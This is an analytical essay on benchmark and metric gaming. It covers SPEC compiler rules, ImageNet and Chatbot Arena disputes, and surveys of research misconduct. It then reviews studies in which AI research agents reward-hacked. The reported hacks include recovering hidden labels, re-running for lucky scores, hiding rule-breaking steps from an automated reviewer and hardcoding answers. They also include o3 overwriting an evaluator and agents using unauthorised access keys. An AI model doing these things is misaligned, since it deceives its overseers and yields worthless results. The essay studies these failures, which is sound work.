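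ServeTheHome estimated the effect by comparing one of these results with a result obtained with a newer Intel processor and a compiler without the optimisation. The processors had nearly identical cores, but the newer one ran at a higher clock speed. It was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on the tenth, the XML converter. ServeTheHome concluded that the optimisation had raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. Intel had removed the optimisation from the compiler before SPEC added the notes.

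The optimised program still had to produce the right output, and it did run faster. The score was misleading because buyers would take it to predict the speed of their own programs. Server makers such as HPE and Dell submitted some of these results and may not have known what the compiler was doing. If so, they were in the same position as the team with the unnoticed clue. The compiler's developers, however, had to know the benchmark's code to write the optimisation.

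### A more exact rule

SPEC (2026) released a new edition of the benchmark in May. The committee responsible for it includes Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA, so competitors decide together what counts as fair. The new rules ban "benchmark specials", methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably apply to real programs written independently.

SPEC provides two objective tests. Under test A, a method is a benchmark special if it recognises a SPEC program by name or similar information, if the compiler contains parts of the program or its data, or if the method needs information that could only have come from the benchmark. Under test B, a method is acceptable if it speeds up at least one independent, real program by more than 1.75%, measured by comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten runs with it off.

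| | Meets test B | Does not meet test B |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets test A** | The committee has to judge | Benchmark special |
| **Does not meet test A** | Acceptable | The committee has to judge |

Two of the four cells still depend on judgement, and SPEC lists indicators on both sides for those. Suppose a compiler speeds up loops by copying their contents several times, and its developers choose seven copies because that suits a SPEC program. It counts in their favour if seven is also close to the best number for some real program. Intel's optimisation would probably meet test A, since it used knowledge of the benchmark's code and data. Intel could then have defended it only by finding a real program that it also helped.

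SPEC also had to add a rule against gaming the new rules. A company could write a "real" program that closely resembles a SPEC program and use it to pass test B, so SPEC forbids programs designed or altered for that purpose. It also reserves the right to review edge cases. Writing the expectation down has made many cases easier to decide, but the committee still has to supply the missing terms, as a court does for a contract.

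### Where careful researchers disagree

People who accept the spirit of a benchmark can still disagree about particular practices, often because they disagree about what the score measures. For example, they may differ on whether it measures one trained classifier or the method that produced it.

One example is picking the best random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Suppose a team trains the same digit classifier with 20 seeds and reports the best score. The classifiers' true accuracies vary around 95% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and testing on 10,000 images adds independent errors with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be about 0.7 points above the mean. About 0.45 points of that is a real advantage of that classifier, and the rest is luck on the test images.

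Someone who uses the trained classifier gets most of the reported gain, but the gain is of no use to someone comparing training methods, because a new seed should bring the accuracy back to 95%. If the team picks the seed on separate data, the test score becomes accurate for that classifier but still overstates the method's typical accuracy. For readers comparing methods, it would be enough to report the average over all 20 seeds or to state that the score is the best of 20.

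Re-running for luck, which means submitting an unchanged method repeatedly so that noise yields a higher score, is harder to defend. If the submissions are identical and only the measurement varies, a higher score reflects no improvement in the method. SPEC's rules guard against a simple version of this: testers must run each program three times and report the median, or run it twice and report the slower time.

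People disagree about tuning on public test scores for another reason. Kaggle entrants can tune on the public scores because Kaggle picks the winner using private data. An academic benchmark may have only one test set, so researchers publish the same score they tuned on. A purist would object that a held-out test set should not guide tuning. A pragmatist could answer that nearly everyone does it and that it did little damage in the Kaggle study and the 2019 replications. Both have a point, since the damage depends on how many scores guide the tuning and how large the test set is.

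SPEC handles the same disagreement by publishing two kinds of score. For the "base" score, testers use one group of compiler settings for all the programs in a set. For the optional "peak" score, they may tune the settings to each program. SPEC even allows "flag mining", which means trying many settings on the benchmark itself to find the fastest. Readers who think this goes too far can look at the base score. Scores still drift somewhat, because compiler developers may also improve their products with the benchmark in mind. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* notes that scores on the same hardware typically rise as an edition of the benchmark ages.

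A quirk in the data is more awkward if it also holds where people will use the classifier. Suppose that 40% of the chest X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with 5% of an equal number from another. A program that ranks scans only by hospital, and breaks ties at random, will rank a patient with pneumonia above one without it about 75% of the time. It will keep doing so as long as only those two hospitals use it and their rates stay the same. That might satisfy an administrator who wants to predict the number of cases, but not a doctor, who already knows which hospital they work in and wanted the program to examine the lungs.

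Under NIST's definition, this depends on the evaluator's intent. SPEC's test B suggests a partial check, trying the classifier on scans from hospitals outside the benchmark. If the advantage disappears, the doctor's objection holds, although the administrator may still not care.

Ensembling, which combines the answers of several models, usually raises accuracy on new data too. If three classifiers each read 95% of digits correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 99.3% of the time. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same images, so voting helps them less. The majority vote among the 700 random lists, by contrast, did not improve accuracy on new images.

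Few people would therefore call an honest ensemble a cheat. Critics object that it takes three times as much computation and can hide which idea produced the improvement. That matters if the benchmark is meant to compare ideas, but much less if it is meant to find the most accurate system. SPEC's rules include a comparable example, in which Company A claims a score of 1,000 and has to disclose that it used 50 chips. Company B can then point out that its own machine scores 999 with 25.

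## Reputational costs and how often researchers break the norms anyway

A researcher who doesn't care about the spirit of a benchmark may still leave an exploit alone for fear of exposure. The standard model of deterrence compares what a breach gains with what it risks. Let G be the gain, p the chance that someone discovers the breach, and L what the researcher then loses. The breach pays when

G > p × L.

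In an invented example, a record score might be worth $20,000 to a young researcher in better job offers, while exposure would cost $1 million in career earnings. Breaking the norms to get that score then pays only if the chance of discovery is below 2%. For a professor near retirement, who would lose only $100,000, the threshold is 20%. Repeated cheating is riskier, because someone who cheats in 20 papers, with a 5% chance of discovery each time, has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, and the first discovery will lead colleagues to check the other 19.

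For an AI research agent whose run ends when the scorer returns a number, the loss from being caught, L, is zero. Somebody may find the exploit a week later, but that can't lower the run's score, so any gain makes the exploit worthwhile even if discovery is certain. A check changes this calculation only if it happens before the score counts. Suppose an honest solution scores 80, an exploit scores 100, and a failed check means zero. If the check catches the exploit with probability p, the exploit's expected score is 100 × (1 − p), which is more than 80 whenever p is below 20%.

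The model describes only what pays. Setting L to zero removes one reason for restraint and leaves open whether the agent has others.

### What a breach can cost

In 2015 a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, faced severe consequences for breaking the ImageNet competition's submission limit, although doing so had probably raised its score very little. The organisers allowed two submissions a week to their test server. ImageNet (2015) announced that the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 47 submissions over the whole period.

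*Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) reports that the organisers asked the Baidu team to stay out of the contest for a year and said it would be unfair to compare its results with other competitors'. The team in effect withdrew its paper. MIT Technology Review called the affair "Machine learning's first cheating scandal", a phrase dswalter repeats in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. Baidu at first spoke of an honest mistake. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Baidu later dismissed a team leader, whom it did not name, and said this person had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

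In a statement quoted by AIwire (2015), Ren Wu, who had apologised on the team's behalf, called the accusation of cheating "baseless". Wu argued that the limit applied to each person, so five authors could have submitted about 260 times, but conceded that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week.

Under either reading of the rule, luck alone could not have helped much. On a test set of 50,000 images, the best of 200 equally good classifiers with a true error rate of 4.5% would appear to have one of about 4.25%. A quarter of a percentage point can matter at the top of a ranking, and tuning on the scores might have added to the gain, but the classifier could still recognise images. The organisers could count the submissions in their server logs, and a breach that anyone can count is easier to punish than one that depends on intent.

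Retractions, in which a journal publicly withdraws a paper, give a broader measure of the loss. *The Retraction Penalty*, by Lu, Jin and colleagues, compared earlier papers by researchers who had a paper retracted with closely matched controls. After a single retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year, even for papers up to a decade older. A researcher whose earlier work collects 300 citations a year would lose about 21 of them annually.

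The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves. Readers may be rewarding candour, or they may assume that self-reported errors were honest mistakes. Either way, L depends on both the breach and how it becomes known.

Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) found in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* that a retraction did little harm to citations of eminent coauthors' earlier work. It substantially reduced citations of less eminent coauthors' earlier work, especially if they had worked with an eminent one. Readers apparently blame the less well-known coauthor.

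Some of the reputational damage falls on researchers who had no part in the paper. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, tracked articles on topics close to those of more than 1,100 retracted papers. Citation rates for related articles published before the retractions fell by a lasting 5 to 10%, and by more when the retracted paper involved fraud or misconduct. A field therefore has a collective reason to discourage breaches, since they also harm its honest members.

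A 7% fall in citations is much less serious than losing a job, but citation counts don't measure lost grants and invitations. All these studies also start from problems that somebody discovered, so they help to estimate L, but p could still be very small.

### People game metrics too

One objection is that researchers often distort their results despite the risk to their careers. *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists* (Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues, 2017) repeated a 2012 American survey that had asked about ten such practices. Of the Italian psychologists who responded, 88% admitted to at least one, and the rates for individual practices were similar in the two countries.

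The American survey had more than 2,000 respondents. In its ordinary version, 63% admitted that they had left some of a study's measures out of a paper, 56% that they had checked whether their results were statistically significant before deciding whether to collect more data, and 46% that they had selectively reported the studies that "worked". Only 0.6% admitted falsifying data. In a second version, the researchers promised to donate more to charity the more truthful the answers appeared. Admissions of falsifying data rose to 1.7%, while admissions of the common practices hardly changed, presumably because few people had felt a need to hide them.

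Respondents who admitted a practice also rated whether it had been defensible, from 0 (no) to 2 (yes). The average rating was 1.84 for leaving out measures and 0.16 for falsifying data. Those who admitted a rare practice had usually done the common ones too. So the psychologists roughly agreed on which practices were worse, but some were willing to go further than others.

These questions asked whether someone had ever used a practice. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, warn that people often confuse the share of researchers who have used a practice with how often they use it. If ten researchers write 20 papers each, and nine of them report selectively in one paper, 90% of the researchers have done it but only 4.5% of the papers are affected. Schneider and colleagues surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries,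 and concluded that many researchers had used such practices, but not systematically.

In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) report on a Dutch national survey completed by 6,813 academics from all fields. Respondents rated how often they had engaged in each of 11 questionable research practices over the previous three years, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The researchers counted 5 or more as frequent, and by that standard 51.3% had frequently engaged in at least one.

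This figure overstates how many people game results, because the list includes failings that don't make a finding look better, such as poor supervision of junior colleagues (15.0%) and inadequate notes (14.5%). The items closest to gaming were failing to submit valid negative studies for publication (17.5%), saying too little about a study's flaws (17.0%) and citing selectively to strengthen a finding (14.0%).

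The survey used randomised response to ask about fabrication (making up data or results) and falsification (manipulating materials, data or results). In a typical version, each respondent secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and tells the truth otherwise. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but the true rate can be estimated from the total. If 22.2% say yes, about 16.7% did so because of the die. The remaining 5.5 points come from the two-thirds who told the truth, and dividing 5.5 by two-thirds gives a true rate of about 8.3%.

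A Dutch survey estimated that about one researcher in twelve had fabricated or falsified something at least once in three years, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 10.3%. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* summarises three earlier meta-analyses, in which 2 to 3% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, while 14 to 30% said they had seen it in colleagues. Several colleagues can witness the same offence, so the gap doesn't prove that people lie about themselves. The Dutch figure could be too high or too low, because only about a fifth of the researchers at the universities supporting the survey responded.

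### Does the fear of discovery deter anyone?

The Dutch survey also allows a rough test of the deterrence model. Respondents estimated how likely reviewers were to detect questionable practices. For each standard deviation increase in this estimate, the odds of having fabricated or falsified were 38% lower, which would lower a rate of 8.3% to about 5.3%. The estimate had no measurable relation to frequent questionable practices, even though the question was about those practices.

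This makes sense if questionable practices do little harm to a researcher's reputation when they come to light. A colleague who learns that someone never wrote up a failed study probably won't think much less of them. When L is close to zero, raising p has little effect, and the gain matters more. Each standard deviation increase in pressure to publish was associated with 22% higher odds of frequent questionable practices, but had no clear relation to fabrication.

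Respondents who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms had 21% lower odds of reporting misconduct and 12% lower odds of reporting frequent questionable practices. These are all correlations from a single survey, so it may simply be that honest people expect reviewers to catch misconduct. Still, the pattern suggests that concern for reputation restrains outright fraud but not the milder practices, which depend on researchers' consciences.

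### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Companies compete for scores in public, and their reputations are worth far more than a single researcher's. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

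*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate ranking for vision models. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none. Singh and colleagues believe that only certain companies knew they could do this.

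To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated choosing the best of many variants, and their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores and had nothing to do with the real Arena. *Feedback on Figure 7*, which sets out the Arena's objection in more detail, reports negligible differences among 50 simulated identical submissions. Both sides have a stake in the dispute,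 as many of the people behind the study work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

The test with identical copies allows a rough estimate of how much luck can raise the best score. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score around 20 points too high. This excess shrinks towards the Arena's negligible figure as each copy receives more votes. Testing variants that really differ raises the best score more, but part of that gain is real, because voters do prefer the winner.

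Singh and colleagues also report a gain that is harder to excuse as luck. The Arena gives companies some of the prompts that its visitors type. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. They also note that the model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

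### Selection and fabrication

These practices differ in how much of the goal remains in the result.

| Practice | What the result is worth | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Making up data | Nothing | Degenerate solution |
| Ranking one model and releasing another | Little to users of the released model | Degenerate solution |
| Training heavily on Arena prompts | A real gain on similar prompts, little elsewhere | Degenerate if the goal is a better model in general |
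| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | Real data, but a misleading picture | Selection, which can become degenerate |
| Publishing the best of many private variants | A real model with an inflated score | Selection |
| Exceeding ImageNet's submission limit | A real classifier, probably with a slightly inflated score | Selection |

Most of the norm violations researchers admit to are forms of selection, in which they do honest work several times and report only the best result, as when a team reports its best random seed. On a large test set this inflates a score only slightly, but it can do more damage in fields with small samples. If a psychologist runs five studies of an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to find it, and a reader who sees only that study will believe in the effect.

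The objection is therefore right about selection, which the risk to reputation barely deters. It is weaker for degenerate solutions. One researcher in twelve producing them is a lot, but most apparently don't, even though inventing data is much easier than collecting it. Conscience explains some of this restraint, and the surveys can't separate its effect from that of reputation. A fair comparison with agents should start from this record rather than from an ideal scientist who never distorts a result.

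### Who loses when an agent did the work

An AI agent can produce a paper's results, but conferences hold people responsible for them. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned text written by language models from its 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conference permits such text for 2027 if authors disclose it. AI systems still can't be authors, and the human authors remain fully responsible. If a program were named as author, any reputational damage would fall on something with no career, earlier papers or standing to lose.

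The machine learning conference ICLR also holds authors "ultimately responsible" for whatever a language model writes for them, and rejects without review any paper that uses one extensively without disclosing it (ICLR, 2025). It holds reviewers responsible in the same way. If an author hides an instruction in a paper telling language models to praise it, ICLR treats this as attempted collusion by the author, but a reviewer who lets a model write the review, and so passes on the praise, also bears the consequences.

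STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has replaced a weakening tacit constraint with written rules for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people knew the conference's high bar and typically held back weaker papers. The organisers don't expect the same restraint from newcomers who generate papers with AI and don't know the standards.

STOC submissions now carry their authors' names, and the organisers post all of them publicly, including those later rejected. One stated reason is that authors "should be willing to stand behind their work". STOC also requires all listed authors to be human and allows nobody to appear on more than five submissions. ICLR has always published rejected papers with their authors' names after review, and now considers this especially valuable because AI has made papers so easy to produce.

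Each STOC submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a listed author, visible on screen, explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* permit reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Only the committee and reviewers see the videos, so a bad one doesn't damage its author's public reputation.

The video tests understanding, so it may not catch a dishonest author who understands the exploit. It would work better against exploits that nobody noticed, because a person who had to explain for 20 minutes how a sorting program works would probably find out that it returns an empty list. But STOC papers mostly contain proofs, where there is no metric to game, so what happens at STOC may not carry over to fields where researchers compete for scores.

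Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the new rules. The conference lists 1,665, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without the rules, so the rules may have deterred some people. But many authors were evidently willing to put their names to what they submitted.

Defenders of agents can reply that nothing essential has changed, because the people behind an agent still have reputations to lose. Sakana AI had to apologise for its kernels even though a program had found the exploit. A supervising researcher who publishes an agent's result takes the same risk, and so has good reason to check it. The check is worthwhile on reputational grounds alone if it costs less than e × p × L, where e is the chance that the result relies on an exploit. With e at 5%, p at 20% and L at $1 million, that limit is $10,000,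 enough to pay for a careful audit.

This reply is right about published results, but the reputational cost affects the agent only indirectly, through its supervisor. It can make the supervisor write stricter instructions or read the code, but the agent's run is over before any of the loss arrives. The supervisor must also suspect something, and one who skims an agent's thousand experiments may miss an exploit, as the server makers who used Intel's compiler may have done. For results that stay inside a laboratory, p is close to zero, and the only remaining reason to check is that relying on a false score will hurt the laboratory.

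It is also uncertain how much reputation a supervisor would lose. In the retractions that Jin and colleagues studied, blame fell on the less eminent coauthors. A paper by one professor and an agent has no junior coauthor, so the professor might bear the whole loss. Or readers might blame the agent as they blamed the less eminent coauthors, and the professor would lose little.

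## What AI research agents do when given a research metric

An agent whose run ends when it receives its score loses nothing if somebody later finds that it used an exploit, but we can't infer from this whether it will use one. Several teams have given agents a research metric and examined the records of what the agents did.

### Nine agents and unlimited scores

The nine agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study of April 2026 had to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The task is a small version of a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues scored the agents by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

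PGR = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

On the main dataset, where the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers after seven days. The agents took 800 hours of combined running time to reach that score, at a cost of about $18,000.

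The agents had the test questions but not the answers. They sent their predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues found four kinds of reward hacking in the records, none of which they had predicted.

The agents looked for clues in the data about which answers were right. In the mathematics problems, the most common answer was often the right one. For the programming problems, the researchers had tried to remove such clues by collecting solutions from many models. But an agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and some groups were right more often than others. These shortcuts also worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside to test whether methods generalise, so that test didn't expose them.

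They also selected models that scored well because of a lucky random seed. In the extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process. Some agents recovered hidden test labels from the scores that the service returned. On the programming problems, agents wrote tests, ran the solutions and used the outcomes as labels. This is a good way to check whether a program works, but it uses neither the weak model nor the strong one, so the resulting PGR provides no evidence about the research question.

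When the researchers patched the set-up, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed no more than about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, they planned their submissions more carefully.

The true score is probably below 0.97. The data clues and the test-running affected the mathematics and programming problems, and Wen and colleagues used the chatbot data for their main result because it was harder to exploit. But lucky seeds and label recovery could raise a score on any of the three datasets. They would have to have raised it by 0.74 for the true score to be as low as 0.23.

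The researchers then tried one of the agents' better ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented it badly, because they tried only one simple way of reading off the large model's preferences. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the data and models the agents worked with. A method can fail in this way without being an exploit, so the failure does not show that the 0.78 came from one.

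### Fewer openings for exploits

Chen, Wen and Kirchner report much less cheating in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 study whose agents converged on a few kinds of training method. An automated monitor scanned the record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. A Claude model then reviewed each suspicious case in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), counting attempts that failed.

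| What the agent did | Methods | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted an unchanged method again, hoping for a luckier score | 26 | 67% |
| Built training data that copied the benchmark's format | 10 | 26% |
| Hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer | 8 | 21% |

Some attempts fit more than one category, so the numbers add up to more than 39. One agent called its situation "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that resubmitting was rational. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well.

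The results contrast with the April study partly because the two teams counted different things. Wen and colleagues list kinds of exploit but don't report what share of attempts used them. Chen and colleagues report the share of methods that involved cheating, and even a small share can mean some cheating in nearly every run. Their ten runs, one for each type of bad behaviour, averaged 160 methods each. If the cheating was spread evenly, a run of that length had a 98% chance of containing at least one case.

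The two set-ups also gave the agents different opportunities. In the August study, an agent submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so it couldn't group them by author or run them as programs, and it had no direct way to recover individual labels. The most common exploit was re-running in the hope of a lucky score, which requires no access to the test.

An exploit on a single benchmark also raised the score less. On each of three to five benchmarks, a method achieved some share of the possible improvement, and the August agents' score was the geometric mean of those shares. If a method's share is 0.1 on each of four benchmarks and an exploit raises one of them to 0.9, the geometric mean rises from 0.1 to 0.17, while an ordinary average would rise to 0.3.

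The August agents also used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 4.6, and an automated reviewer had to approve each method's code before it could be scored. Because all these changes happened at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Runs that became lotteries

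Agents can spend a whole run repeating experiments in the hope of a lucky score. In 2026 an alignment team gave three research tasks to groups of four to six Claude agents, which typically worked for about 16 hours. The agents posted each result with a hypothesis, a program scored the result with a held-out metric, and a leaderboard ranked it. The agents could read one another's work. Partway through, the team made copies of an agent's conversation and asked each copy what it was trying to achieve.

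In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the supervising researcher thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the public practice metric and was optimising the held-out one directly. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise, and then made at least ten nearly identical submissions in a row.

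In the most open-ended run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety were spreading to the researchers who use it. A language model scored the posts. The agents discovered almost immediately that its scores were noisy, and all of them ended up resubmitting the same text repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. Much the same thing happened when the team repeated the task with another Claude model. One agent in the repeat, which had restarted with no memory of the earlier work, began to collect and analyse real data from a forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

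This task may have encouraged bad research. The agents had to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance, and they could have inferred that nobody cared much about accuracy.

The remaining task produced the best research, even though its metric was useless. The agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. Submissions reached the highest possible score almost at once, so the metric could no longer show which methods were better. The agents responded by designing harder tests, which they used to improve their methods, and they found a way to make backdoors survive random further training. A repeat with one fewer agent went almost the same way.

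The team thinks that being unable to raise the number freed the agents to pursue its purpose. That is plausible, but two runs of one task can't rule out other explanations. Whether a backdoor survives is also much easier to test honestly than the quality of a blog post. And the agents still had numbers to raise, on tests they had written themselves. Even so, the result separates them from evolutionary search, because they evidently had some idea of what the metric was for. When a fitness function is saturated, all the best candidates score the same, so selection can't favor any of them and the population drifts.

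The team found this run hard to check, because the agents' descriptions of their work became less and less comprehensible as it went on.

### Loose rules and visible answers

Most research code was written for colleagues who already know how to use it, and agents can exploit what it doesn't rule out. In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks from five scientific benchmarks, with the original papers, code and data. On five of them, the agent seriously gamed the evaluation. It reported scores on a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose between models, changed the evaluation script or wrote final outputs directly into the code. In some cases it claimed that the official metric was wrong, or that it had accidentally deleted a legitimate model.

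Zhong and colleagues point out that such behaviour need not be malicious. Many of these code collections lack a clear definition of the metric or a fixed split between training and test data, so an agent has to make choices, and favourable choices raise its score. After the researchers cleaned up the tasks and withheld the test data, their auditors flagged no runs in the main study, which covered 25 tasks and four agents.

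Agents sometimes broke clear rules. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents ten hours and one processor to train a raw language model to do well on a chosen benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test data and handing in a different model. Some agents trained on the test data anyway. Others submitted a finished version of the model that they had downloaded, or found access keys to a paid AI service and used them without permission to generate training data. Agents could gain a lot by submitting a finished model, since the official ones scored 51.1% on average and the best agent only 23.2%. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

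Two agents can also respond differently to the same gap in the rules. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used a task from their own app, which helps people memorise the Quran. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each worked on a program that identifies, from an error-prone transcript of a recitation, which verses the person recited and where each one begins. The program's score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

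| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per run | 12 to 13 | 16 to 30 |
| Average final score (lower is better) | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Verse numbers written into the final program | 0, 0 and 0 | 39, 19 and 41 |

All six runs reached the same general algorithm. Codex was only moderately ahead by the thirteenth experiment, when Claude had stopped. It gained most of its tenfold lead after that, largely by adding special cases for individual recordings. One Codex program contained an entry that matched a particular garbled transcript to its correct verse. Claude refused to write such special cases and described the remaining errors as unwinnable.

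The instructions didn't forbid what Codex did. There was no held-out test, and the error report printed the correct verse after each mistake. When Askarbekuly and colleagues closed both gaps, told the agents about the held-out test and isolated the runs from one another, Codex wrote no verse numbers into its programs. Its programs then identified and divided verses in new recordings better than Claude's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. So Codex had been adding memorised answers to a good algorithm, and those answers wouldn't have helped anyone using the app. The experiment included only three runs of each agent on a single task, so it can't show that either company's agents generally behave this way.

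While preparing the second experiment, the researchers also caught a Codex run reading a rival agent's unfinished solution through a shared record of code changes, and they discarded the run.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports the most direct attacks on a scorer. It was published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and the attacks were made by OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. When asked to write a fast kernel, o3 found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it and switched off part of the timing. On another task, it replaced the evaluator with one that gave every program full marks.

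*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains why one RE-Bench task is especially easy to exploit. The agent has to speed up a training script while leaving the finished model almost unchanged. The scorer compares the new model with a reference copy, and the agent can submit the reference copy itself.

On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR says hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, a broader set of its tasks, where o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. This implies a rate of at least 30% on RE-Bench. One reason for the difference may be that RE-Bench lets the model read the whole scoring function. Hacking was also common on *BAITBENCH*, which plants shortcuts deliberately, with 57.1% of the judges' decisions classing the final solution as reward hacking.

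### Choosing which results to report

Other systems run a whole project, from the idea to the finished paper, which gives them more ways to look good. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task in which a program has to accept or reject strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. Because the task was new, the systems could not have memorised the answers.

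To see how the systems choose results, Luo and colleagues assembled sets of five candidate experiments and then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. This change would not affect a system that kept the test data for a final check. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. The systems' developers are partly responsible, because they let the part that chooses between experiments see the test scores.

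The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easy benchmarks. Luo and colleagues gave it 20 datasets in five grades of difficulty. When the system had access to the best previous score on each, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest grade, compared with 18.0% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the test items, which limited an honest score to about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. It had used a smaller sample or made up its own data, rather than peeking at the test labels, and it sometimes did not mention such changes in the finished papers. Luo and colleagues also checked whether any system reported whichever of two metrics made its result look better, and found no evidence that one did. The choice of metric depended partly on which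 one the instructions had listed first.

### A metric that the agent took for granted

An agent can also follow the rules, report everything and still produce something useless. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations. In one of their two systems, the agent had to sort millions of books into a hierarchy of clusters that customers could browse. The metric was the average similarity of the books within a cluster, at three levels:

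weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1 is the similarity within the broadest clusters and L3 the similarity within the narrowest. The agent found it could raise this score by letting the system make as many clusters as possible. Smaller clusters contain more similar books, but many clusters at the deeper levels held only one book, which leaves a customer nothing to browse.

Chandran and colleagues restricted the agent's settings and added a measure of how usable the clusters were. They report that the agent never questioned the metric or asked whether its targets were achievable. In 15 runs, it never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size together, and the researchers concluded that the targets conflicted. An engineer who opened a few clusters might have noticed the problem on the first day, although the people who wrote the metric had not foreseen it.

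The agent also forgot earlier results, even though it kept a log. Its instructions said that training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, had failed and should not be tried again, but it tried this at least six more times. Forgetting may therefore limit what some agents learn from earlier scores, as it does with people.

### Familiar and rare exploits

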